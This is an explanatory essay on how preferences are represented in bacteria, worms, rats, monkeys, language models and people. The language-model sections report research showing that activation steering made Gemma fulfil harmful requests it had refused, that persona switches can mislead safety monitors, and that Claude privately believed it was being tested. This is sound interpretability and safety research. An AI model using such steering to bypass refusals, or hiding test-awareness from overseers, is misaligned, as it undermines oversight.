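### Two receptors in a bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a random new direction. The cell delays the next tumble while conditions are improving, which tends to bring it closer to food even though it cannot steer.

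*Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes the chain of signals behind this. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, which activates a messenger protein that makes the motors turn clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active, less of the messenger reaches the motors, and the run lasts longer. Other enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which restores the first enzyme's original activity. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* explains that once the concentration levels off, the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate, however much attractant surrounds it. The tags therefore act as a short-term memory that lets the cell detect whether conditions are getting better or worse.

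The two most common of *E. coli*'s five receptor types are Tar, which detects methyl-aspartate, and Tsr, which detects serine. In 2010 Kalinin and colleagues exposed the bacteria to both attractants at once, with the concentrations rising in opposite directions. The population's direction of movement depended on its ratio of Tar to Tsr, which shifts as a culture becomes more crowded.

*A Mathematical Description of Bacterial Chemotaxis in Response to Two Stimuli* (Park and Aminzare, 2020) models how the ratio of Tar to Tsr receptors determines which attractant a cell moves towards. In the model, each attractant affects the cell through its percentage change in concentration, weighted by the share of receptors that detect it. Suppose that swimming to the right raises methyl-aspartate by 1 per cent and lowers serine by 1 per cent. For a cell with 40 per cent Tar and 60 per cent Tsr, the sum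 is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so the cell tumbles sooner when it heads right, and therefore drifts left, towards the serine. With the shares swapped, the sum is +0.2 and the cell drifts right. If serine fell by 2 per cent instead of 1, the cell would need two Tar receptors for every Tsr to drift neither way.

The ratio does well on all three tests. It predicts which attractant the bacteria prefer, it changes when the preference changes, and bacteria that lack the gene for Tsr barely respond to serine. The same two receptors also give *E. coli* a preferred acidity. They respond to acid in opposite ways, and *Opposite responses by different chemoreceptors set a tunable preference point* reports that the acidity at which these responses balance is adjustable.

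But nothing in the cell represents serine as better than methyl-aspartate. The two signals merge at the enzyme, and after that the cell registers only improvement or decline. The three tests do not distinguish between ranking the attractants and being more sensitive to one of them, and in a creature this simple there may be no difference.

### A worm with its head between two foods

The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that researchers can examine them one at a time. Katzen and colleagues used suction to hold each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid. Each stream carried a different kind of bacteria, and worms grow faster on one kind than on the other. The worm's head could swing freely between the streams while electrodes recorded every swallow.

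The set-up let the researchers treat the worm as a shopper. Every swallow from one stream is a swallow the worm can't take from the other, and diluting a food acts like raising its price, because each swallow then contains fewer bacteria. Each worm fed for 12 minutes at one of seven combinations of prices. The averaged choices contained none of the contradictions that Afriat's test detects.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because worms that chose at random would have passed 87 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict their choices on a harder set of 11 budgets, which random choosers pass only 6 per cent of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98 per cent of the time. Each real worm faced only one combination of prices, so the experiment shows that worms are consistent on average but can't show whether any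 single worm is.

Katzen and colleagues also show how a worm could be consistent without storing a utility for each food. They prove that, with two foods, a chooser never contradicts itself if it spends a larger share of its swallows on a food whenever that food becomes relatively cheaper. The inconsistent shopper described earlier, who bought (2,4) and then (4,2), did the opposite, spending 20 per cent of its budget on the first good when it was cheap and 80 per cent when it was expensive. The worms swallowed at about the same rate in both streams, and ate more of one food by keeping their heads in it for longer. To do this, they need only a rule that bends the head further towards whichever side smells better.

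The researchers then looked for utility in AWC, a pair of smell neurons that can alter how far the head bends. The results for the three tests diverge:

- AWC changes with the preference. After the worms had spent a day with both foods, they preferred the better one more strongly, and AWC reacted more strongly when that food disappeared.
- Interfering with AWC affects choice. Mutants with defects in AWC and one other pair of neurons still preferred the better food, but experience had no detectable effect on them. In *The olfactory receptor SNIF-1 mediates foraging for leucine-enriched diets in C. elegans* (2026), worms without AWC largely lost their preference for food enriched with leucine, a nutrient. Disabling another pair of smell neurons did not have this effect.
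- AWC does not predict choice. Besides failing to track the utility of what the worms ate, as mentioned earlier, its activity did not track their preference between the foods across the seven price combinations. It was most active when the two foods were equally dense, so that density gave no clue to which was better.

Katzen and colleagues suggest that AWC signals how the foods compare in quality, based on the worm's past experience. If so, removing AWC may abolish a preference much as a blocked nose would. They think the worm's representation of the foods is probably spread over some or all of its 12 pairs of food-sensing neurons. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) traces even some flaws in the worm's choices to single sensory neurons.

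### Spoiling a rat's food

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In ordinary training the rat behaves the same way in both cases, so we could predict its pressing from neural recordings without knowing what its brain had stored.

In the devaluation test, an experimenter separates the two by putting the rat off its food and then seeing whether it still presses the lever. Adams and Dickinson did this with a drug in the experiment described earlier. A rat that presses as hard as before has a habit, while one that slows down must have stored something about the pellets. Instead of using a drug, the experimenter can let a rat eat its fill of one of two foods and then offer it a lever for each. If the rat neglects only the lever for the food it has just eaten, general tiredness or loss of appetite can't be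 the reason.

In 2004, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine used this test on rats whose brains they had deliberately damaged. They trained the rats for long enough that healthy ones kept pressing for sugar even after nausea had put them off it. Rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, pressed less after the same treatment, as if they had never formed the habit. A year later, the researchers found that, by contrast, rats with damage to part of the inner striatum kept pressing for sugar they no longer wanted.

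So the same act can depend on two sets of circuits in different places, only one of which responds to the food's value. A researcher would not find a rat's taste for sugar in the circuits that drive its well-practised pressing. A strong habit still counts as a preference in the sense used here, because it ranks pressing above doing nothing, but it ranks acts rather than outcomes.

### Neurons that follow a monkey's exchange rate

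A monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice will still take the apple if there is enough of it. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses one unit of grape juice and three units of apple equally often. For this monkey, one unit of grape is worth three of apple.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad used such exchange rates in 2006 to interpret recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Suppose one unit of grape juice is worth three units of apple to a monkey, and it chooses between one unit of grape and 1, 2, 4 or 6 units of apple. It takes the grape in the first two cases and the apple in the last two, so the juice it chooses is worth 3, 3, 4 and 6 units of apple, while the amounts it drinks are 1, 1, 4 and 6. A neuron whose firing follows the first series is tracking the juice's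 value to the monkey, not its volume or type.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex that tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. Other neurons in the region tracked the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey chose it, and a third group indicated which juice it had chosen. Their firing did not depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that many later studies confirmed and extended the finding.

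There is also evidence that these signals change when the preference does. Some neurons in the region respond to a smell that the animal has learned to associate with a particular juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of theories about the region, describes experiments in which the response to the same smell weakened once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice and so valued it less.

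### Why noise forces the scale to move

Firing rates are poorly suited to storing large numbers. Suppose a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, and its count varies by about 5 when the same reward is repeated. It can then distinguish about 20 levels of reward. If rewards range from 0 to 10, each level covers 0.5 units. If they range from 0 to 1,000, each level covers 50 units, and the neuron can't tell a reward of 10 from one of 40.

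Averaging over a hundred neurons with independent noise would separate only ten times as many levels as one neuron can, and real neurons gain less because they share some of their noise. Adjusting the scale to the current range of rewards takes fewer resources. Robson and Robalino compare this to setting the range on a voltmeter. The needle barely moves if the range is too high and sticks at the top if it is too low.

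They make this precise with a simple model. A creature must choose the better of two rewards but can perceive only which interval each falls into, and it guesses if both fall into the same one. A single threshold works best at the median reward, with half of all rewards on each side. Both rewards then land on the same side half the time, and half of those guesses are wrong, so the creature errs in 25 per cent of its choices. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, it would err in 41 per cent. With N thresholds, the best arrangement puts an equal share of rewards in each interval, and the error rate falls to 1/(2(N + 1)), which is 5 per cent for nine thresholds.

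A creature can find this arrangement without knowing the distribution of rewards. Whenever a reward falls between two thresholds, both move a small step towards it. The intervals between thresholds therefore shrink where rewards are common and widen where they are rare, until each interval contains about the same share of rewards.

If utility is the number of thresholds that a reward exceeds, a lasting increase in rewards raises utility only temporarily. Robson and Robalino simulated a creature with nine thresholds whose average reward suddenly rose from 0.5 to 0.83 on a scale of 0 to 1 and stayed there. Its average utility jumped at first, then fell back to its old level as the thresholds rose.

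When rewards rise steadily, by contrast, the thresholds always lag a little behind, so the rewards keep looking good and utility settles at a higher, constant level. Robson and Robalino connect this with a pattern that Richard Easterlin described in 1974, that richer people in a country report more satisfaction than poorer ones, while there is less evidence that satisfaction climbs as the whole country grows richer. This link assumes that the signal that guides choice is also what people feel, which they suggest only tentatively. They also cite Frank and Hutchens, who found that the pay of intercity bus drivers and airline pilots rises with years of service, even though long service seems to do little for performance and many pilots had learned to fly in the military. Frank and Hutchens argue that people like their pay to rise. The model would explain this preference if people foresee how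 their utility will adapt and judge a job by the average utility it will bring, whether or not they feel that utility as pleasure.

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that the firing of monkeys' value neurons rises less steeply per unit of value when the range on offer is wider. This rescaling could distort choices. Suppose a monkey likes two juices equally, drop for drop, and the offers run up to 10 drops of one and 5 of the other. If each group of neurons uses its full range of firing, 5 drops of the second juice produce as many spikes as 10 drops of the first. A circuit that only compared spikes would treat the two offers as equal. But monkeys' preferences do not shift when the range changes, so the brain must correct for the rescaling between the value signal and the choice. A researcher who compares firing rates recorded in two settings has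 to make the same correction.

### Changing a monkey's choice with a current

Because of the correction, each spike in the example counts for twice as much when it concerns the juice with the wider range, so an electrode that adds the same few spikes to both groups of neurons should tilt the monkey towards that juice. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory published a test of this in 2020, using a current of 50 microamps in 96 sessions with two monkeys. The monkeys' choices did shift towards the juice with the wider range. In 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, the researchers changed the ranges but kept the same juices and left the electrode in place, and the shift changed accordingly. We would not expect this pattern if the current merely disrupted the region.

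It was less clear whether the orbitofrontal cortex also compares the values. Stronger currents had made choices more erratic, but they might have spread to nearby fibres and disturbed other parts of the brain. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used only 5 to 15 microamps. They showed each of two monkeys two offers, one after the other, and the monkey chose by looking towards the one it wanted. Each session had about 400 trials, and they applied the current in roughly half of them, during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42.

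A monkey has to assess both offers, but it can't compare them until it has seen the second. Unlike current during the first offer, current during the second made choices more erratic, though it left the exchange rate between the juices about the same. The monkeys did not respond more slowly, abandon more trials, or fall back on repeating their last choice or favouring one side. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region helps to compare values as well as to represent them.

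The current might instead have added noise only to the value of the second offer, which would also make choices more erratic. But current applied during the first offer had no such effect, which counts against this explanation unless the brain had time to recover before the second offer appeared.

### Choosing without stored values

In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not, by default, represent value on a common scale and use it to choose. Consistent choices, they point out, show only that an animal behaves as if it had a utility function. The worm's head-bending rule illustrates this. People can also use heuristics that involve no overall value, such as comparing two flats on rent and looking at size only if the rents are close. Neurons that fire more as value rises may be tracking something else that rises with it, such as attention or arousal.

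They suggest instead that animals learn a policy directly, strengthening whichever acts have worked in a given situation without first working out what each option is worth. Some artificial systems learn this way and choose well.

The two accounts differ most over new combinations. Suppose a monkey has chosen between grape and apple juice many times, and between apple and cherry, but never between grape and cherry. If it stores a value for each juice, it can compare grape with cherry at once. If it has only learned what to do with each familiar pair, it has to learn the new pair or guess.

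Studies that silence the orbitofrontal cortex give mixed support to Hayden and Niv. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the middle part of the region while rats chose between foods, and the rats' choices stayed the same. The group had already found the same for the outer part. The silencing did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more effort than the last, so it was working. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reports that silencing the outer part in mice made their choices between juices more erratic. The mice tended to repeat their last choice or to lick on one side.

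Practice may explain part of the disagreement. In 2020 Gardner and others gave rats new pairs of familiar foods. Even untreated rats took time to settle on a preference, and silencing the outer part of the region made it harder for rats to do so. So the region seems to matter most when an animal has to work out how options compare, and less once the comparison is familiar.

An older experiment on monkeys supports the same conclusion. In 2004, Izquierdo, Suda and Murray reported on four monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex they had removed on both sides. The monkeys had learned which objects covered which foods. After eating their fill of one food, they were worse than healthy monkeys at avoiding the objects that covered it. But when they could see the foods, they avoided the one they had just eaten, as healthy monkeys did. The removed tissue therefore can't have been the only store of how much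 they liked each food. It seems to have helped them work out an object's value from the food underneath.

Defenders of stored values can reply that the 2020 stimulation results are hard to explain if value neurons reflect only attention or arousal, since the shift in choices depended on the range of amounts offered of each juice. Someone who favours policies could answer that the neurons carry the strength of the monkey's tendency to take each juice, scaled to that range. This answer concedes much of the stored-value view, because such a signal ranks the juices and drives the choice. The remaining dispute is whether the monkey would use the same signal to compare grape juice with something very different, such as a nap or a chance to groom.

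Under the definition used here, a policy that makes some acts more likely than others is still a preference, so creatures would still have preferences if Hayden and Niv are right. But those preferences would be stored as connections from situations to acts, and researchers looking for a value attached to each option would not find one.

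## Finding where preferences are stored in artificial neural networks

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a monkey's brain stores values or policies. Programmers can build a machine that stores either, or they can write down what the machine should aim for. Game-playing programs include examples of all three.

Early chess programs scored a position by adding up the values of the pieces: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn. They looked a few moves ahead and chose the move that led to the best score. Anyone can read such a written objective or paste it into another program. If we change the 9 to a 4, the program will give up its queen for a rook. But the objective alone doesn't predict every choice. Suppose the program looks six moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. It may give up a pawn to delay the loss until the eighth move, which is beyond its search.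 Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that its objective rewards losing pawns.

A written objective can also belong to something other than the agent. In CoinRun, for example, the reward for coins was part of the training program, not of the agents that ran past the coin.

Later chess programs learned a neural network that takes in a position and estimates the chance of winning, say 70 per cent. None of the network's millions of numbers is the worth of a queen. To measure that, we would have to remove the queen from many positions and see how far the estimate falls. The estimate also combines what the program aims for with what it expects. After more training against stronger opponents, it might drop from 70 to 50 per cent, even though the program aims to win just as much as before. We can copy the network into any program that describes positions in the same format. We would have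 to retrain the network to change how it values queens, but we could reverse the program's aim just by making it choose the move with the lowest estimate. The program would then lose on purpose, but clumsily, because the network estimates its chances when it plays to win.

The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves is a policy, which maps a position directly to a probability for each move. We can read off which move it favours, but not an estimate of how good the position is. To copy its preferences, we have to copy the whole network or train another one to imitate its moves. If we retrain it to avoid one move, its play may change elsewhere too.

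A language model also has the form of a policy, but it chooses the next word instead of the next move. Its designers didn't give it a separate component for values, but it might still compute something like a value while producing an answer if doing so helped during training.

### Reading a ranking from activations

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a value in two openly available models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Models like these split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations (5,376 of them in Gemma). Activations depend on the text and last only while the model processes it, whereas the network's weights are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next.

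A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something from activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose a token had only three activations, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the probe's coefficients were 2, −1 and 0. The score would be 2 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.8. The coefficients also define a direction. If we add a tenth of each coefficient to the matching activation, we get 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, and the score rises to 1.3.

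The researchers first measured the models' revealed preferences. They drew 6,000 tasks from sources that included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for imagined outcomes. They then recorded the model's activations at the end of each task prompt and fitted a probe to predict the task's utility from them.

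The probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks not used to fit the probe. A correlation of 0.87 means the scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in utility.

The probe could have reached this accuracy without finding a ranking. If a model likes writing fiction and avoids harmful requests, a probe that only recognised fiction and harm would predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 of them and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe that had learned only the average appeal of each topic would have failed this test, because it would have had no average for the new topic. But the probe could still be relying on features that tasks share across topics, such as difficulty or tone.

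The researchers also fitted a probe to a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into numbers representing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the models' own probes did, and the gap was larger on topics left out of the fitting. So the models' activations contain information about their choices that the encoder's output lacks. But the models are larger than the encoder and may just represent content in more detail. The encoder's probe may also reflect some evaluation as well as content, because the researchers fitted it to the same utilities. In one comparison, it separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the models' own probes did.

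A stronger check keeps the task the same and changes the preference. When the researchers told a model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose and fell with the model's choices, at a correlation of about 0.95. In a harder version, they told the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. It was unclear from the prompt which preference should matter more, but the change in the score still followed the change in the model's choices, at a correlation of 0.88. Because the tasks stayed the same, their content can't explain these shifts, but the score might still reflect how well a task fits the instructions rather than how good it is to the model.

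### Changing the choice

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations, which the network may not use. To test whether Gemma used the direction their probe had found, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for another while Gemma read both tasks, a technique called steering. The change was at most 6 per cent of the activations' typical size. At full strength, Gemma chose a task about 1 per cent of the time when they subtracted the direction from its activations, and about 99 per cent of the time when they added it. Steering worked almost as well when one task was harmful and the other was not.

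Random directions of the same size had no effect, so Gemma was not just reacting to a disturbance. But a random direction usually doesn't represent anything, and a stricter control would use a direction that represents something else, such as the difficulty of the task. Steering also provides some evidence that the direction does not merely increase obedience to the prompt. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, boosting a helpful task could still make Gemma choose it, whereas greater obedience should have favoured the harmful task.

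Gemma's direction passes all three tests used earlier for brains (prediction, change and intervention), while Qwen's passes only the first two. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, steering moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, and steering Qwen much more strongly did not help. A probe can therefore read a model's preferences very accurately from a direction that gives almost no control over them. Steering may be weaker in Qwen because it sends each token through only some of its many sub-networks.

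Even in Gemma, where adding the direction is enough to change a choice, the model can choose without it, probably because many other directions also contribute to the preference. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same, while removing a random direction changed 4 to 25 per cent.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying them at a single layer between layers 28 and 34 reversed the choice more than half the time, while copying them before layer 25 or after layer 34 had almost no effect. Steering the activations on the text of the tasks worked best earlier, between layers 17 and 26. Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks as it reads them, gather the result at the end of the prompt, and then use it to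 answer.

These experiments all concern activations, but lasting preferences must be stored in the weights, and a probe does not show which ones. When a prompt changes a preference, the preference is stored partly in the prompt, which anyone can read, copy or edit. A developer who wanted to change Gemma's preferences by steering would have to steer it every time it ran, and would probably change more than intended. When Gilg and colleagues steered along their direction throughout a conversation, Gemma fulfilled 65 per cent of a set of harmful requests, all of which it had refused without steering. When they steered in the opposite direction, it began to refuse harmless requests.

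### Whose preferences the probe finds

Gilg and colleagues derived the Gemma probe from choices the model made as its default persona, the helpful assistant. They then wrote prompts for six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and an evil character who enjoys suffering. They measured each persona's preferences separately and applied the assistant's probe to the activations each one produced.

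For all six personas, the probe predicted preferences better than assuming that every persona shares the assistant's tastes would, so it was detecting more than what the assistant likes. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's and +0.24 with the probe's scores. The probe's prediction was still weak, accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Steering gave clearer results. On average across the six personas, the chance of choosing a task was about 5 per cent when the researchers steered against it and about 95 per cent when they steered towards it.

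The researchers also gave Gemma ready-made replies that fulfilled harmful or harmless requests, and read the probe at the end of each reply. The harmless replies scored higher when Gemma was the assistant, and the harmful ones scored higher when it was the evil persona. The text encoder's scores did not reverse. In Qwen, and in both models when the researchers read the probe after the request, the difference shrank under the evil persona but did not reverse.

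A model's personas seem to share part of the machinery for registering that something is good, but each ranks different things highest. Some writers think that all the personas are masks worn by one underlying agent. The shared direction doesn't establish this, because agents with different preferences could use the same machinery to evaluate things.

If one agent's tastes influenced every persona, probes trained on different personas should all be biased towards the same ranking of tasks. Gilg and colleagues found no special bias towards the assistant. After they allowed for the persona each probe was trained on and the persona it was tested on, the errors resembled the mathematician's tastes slightly more than the assistant's. The main bias was towards whichever persona the probe was trained on. When they applied a probe trained on one non-default persona to another, its predictions had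 an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's tastes and 0.43 with the second's. This is evidence against the assistant underlying the other personas. It doesn't rule out an underlying agent whose tastes resemble none of the seven personas', or one that doesn't care which task it completes.

The characters a model plays may not always use the same activations to represent their preferences. The researchers trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, so that the character was in its weights as well as its prompt. Neither the assistant's probe nor the sadist's could predict the other character's preferences. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, an assistant's probe did predict the preferences of characters trained into the weights. Small models may have to reuse the same activations for many characters, while larger ones may have enough capacity to keep them separate.

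An investigator who reports a model's preferences should therefore say which persona they belong to. A safety monitor built on the assistant persona's activations might give misleading results if the model has switched to another persona, because a high score would then indicate what that other persona regards as good.

### A preference that the transcript doesn't show

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma while it was reading its options. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether steering could affect a choice made after the steering had ended. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. A reader of the transcript can't see this cache.

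The researchers first needed a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is. They had another model write short first-person passages about states such as contentment, relief, frustration and dread. They then subtracted the average activations for the negative passages from those for the positive ones, and removed patterns that also varied among neutral passages.

In the main experiment, a model made six imaginary visits to each of two zones with meaningless names, such as W6 and H0, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers did not steer the model while it wrote. They then fed the finished conversation through it again, steering the model only during the visits to one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so any difference in the model's choice had to come from the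 cache.

The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone. In one conversation with the model OLMo-2-32B, the odds in favour of zone W6 rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model would have chosen W6 anyway, because it had described that zone as cosy and the other as sterile. Hidden valence can therefore strengthen a preference without changing the choice.

When the researchers asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed, which suggests that steering hadn't merely made one zone more noticeable. They also used the stricter kind of control, steering along directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. These had smaller effects in the five models that clearly responded to valence. The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect on the main question. Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's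 choices almost completely, so a direction fitted to choices may not capture the same thing as one built from emotional passages.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo saved at different stages of training. In the version trained only to predict text, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice. The effect grew mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction hardly changed between these versions, so the early model could already represent states as good or bad. Under the definition used here, that representation became part of a preference only when training connected it to choice.

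The valence seems to attach to the zone rather than to the model's own experience. When the text described visits by a woman called Maya, steering those visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering the model's own visits. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose. A rat, by contrast, learns to prefer a chamber associated with a drug by receiving the drug there itself.

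In a last experiment, the researchers imposed steering on OLMo and gave it a tool that would remove the steering from its next reply. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and 7 per cent under steering in random directions. Another tool let it apply positive steering to itself, but within the margin of error it used this tool no more often under imposed steering than without it. The model could read what it had written while steered, so the experiment can't show whether it was responding to its hidden state or to that text. The experiment also covers only one model, and the main experiments involve only zones with no consequences. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that none of the results show that the models feel anything.

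### Putting activations into words

Researchers must decide what to look for before they build a probe or a valence direction. Other tools describe whatever the activations contain. The Jacobian lens, for example, lists the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably picks out the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

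*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing activations in sentences. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns activations into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When the researchers used the method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. They supported these findings with other methods.

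Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking networks into understandable parts and explaining how those parts work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Translating a network's internal activity into text already works well enough to support monitors that Anthropic uses, but the team doesn't consider it reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

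The training described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The phrase "would rather write the poem" may appear in a description because it helps the second copy rebuild the activations, even though the model has no such preference. An investigator could test the phrase by changing "poem" to "essay", having the second copy turn the new description into activations, and putting those into the original model. If the original description captured a preference that drives the choice, the model should now tend to pick the essay. This test wouldn't show whether the model could have reported that preference itself.

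## Testing how well people know their own preferences

Most people can say at once whether they prefer tea or coffee, but their answer may be wrong, or right only because they guessed well. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the person's choices, and grounded, meaning that it has the same internal causes as those choices. The man who consulted his old tickets about aisle seats gave a report that was faithful but not grounded.

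### Four ways to find out what you want

Suppose a school offers Ruth, a history teacher, the job of head, and she wonders whether she wants it.

Ruth could watch her own behaviour. If she has left the letter unanswered for two weeks, perhaps she doesn't want the job. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people often learn their attitudes this way, particularly when they have no strong feelings to go on. But the same behaviour can fit many preferences, and Ruth may be delaying only because she dreads the conversation with her present colleagues.

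Looking inward for excitement or dread may not reveal what a person prefers, because it is often unclear what a feeling is about, and some preferences produce hardly any feeling. The cocaine users who pressed one button more often, while insisting that both delivered placebo, would have found almost nothing this way.

Some philosophers think a person can tell whether she wants a job by thinking about the job instead of examining herself, a view known as the transparency account. Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world politics and not about your own mind. Richard Moran built on this to argue that people can speak with authority about their own attitudes because they often form them by weighing reasons. Alex Byrne extends the idea to desire with a rule: if an option is desirable, conclude that you want it.

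Lauren Ashwell objects that what we judge valuable can differ from what we know we want. Ruth may judge that the job is worthwhile and still know that she doesn't want it. Byrne understands "desirable" broadly enough to include comfort and pleasure, so he can say that she also sees something desirable in her quiet afternoons. But Ruth can't tell which side will prevail just by listing the attractions of each. The night before, the woman who stays in bed could correctly describe the merits of the run and the warmth of the bed, and still be wrong about what she will do in the morning.

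Finally, Ruth could imagine being head and see how it feels. But she may picture the assemblies and the salary and leave out the budget meetings. Even if she correctly predicted how much she would enjoy the job, that wouldn't settle whether she would choose it, because people can want things they don't enjoy.

### Comparing stated weights with actual ones

Ruth has only one decision to make, so her answer is hard to check. If a person makes many similar choices, researchers can work out how much each feature counted and compare that with how much the person says it counted.

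Suppose a woman's choices between flats fit weights of 5 for size, 3 for light and 1 for quiet, but she reports weights of 4, 4 and 1. Both sets average 3, so the actual weights differ from their average by 2, 0 and −2, and the reported ones by 1, 1 and −2. Multiplying the matching differences and adding the results gives 2 + 0 + 4 = 6. The squared differences add up to 8 for the actual weights and 6 for the reported ones. The correlation between the two sets is 6 divided by the square root of 8 × 6, or about 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

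This measure can give a perfect score to inaccurate weights. If she had reported 5, 4 and 3, she would have scored 1, even though those weights imply that size matters less than twice as much as quiet, when it matters five times as much. With only three features, luck can also produce a good score. If she knew that the weights were 5, 3 and 1 but assigned them to the features at random, she would score at least 0.5 half the time. Researchers therefore need more features, many people, or both.

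A high correlation shows that a report is faithful. To find out whether it is also grounded, researchers need to know how well someone else could have predicted the person's preferences from the same evidence.

### Stockings, faces and break-ups

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known case against introspection. In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

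Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices using general theories about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing the actual causes. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies supports this more directly. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect. So the readers' reports seem to have been no more informative than an outsider's guesses.

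Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in these studies. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't show that people would fail if they paid attention to their thinking as it happened.

Newell and Shanks, in their critical review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argue that the shoppers may have been telling the truth. They could have looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. Since the pairs were identical, this rule would always lead them to the far-right pair. They would have been comparing quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it determined the order. To show that they were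 unaware of how they chose, someone would have had to ask whether they compared the pairs in sequence, and nobody did. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

This is a good defence of the shoppers' account of how they decided, but it doesn't make them good at predicting themselves. A shopper who believed she had picked the best pair would presumably have expected to pick it wherever it lay, and she would often have been wrong. The study is also weak evidence about preferences, since the pairs were identical and nobody had a reason to prefer one. The shoppers were mistaken about why they made a single choice, and people may know what they generally prefer without knowing why they made a particular choice.

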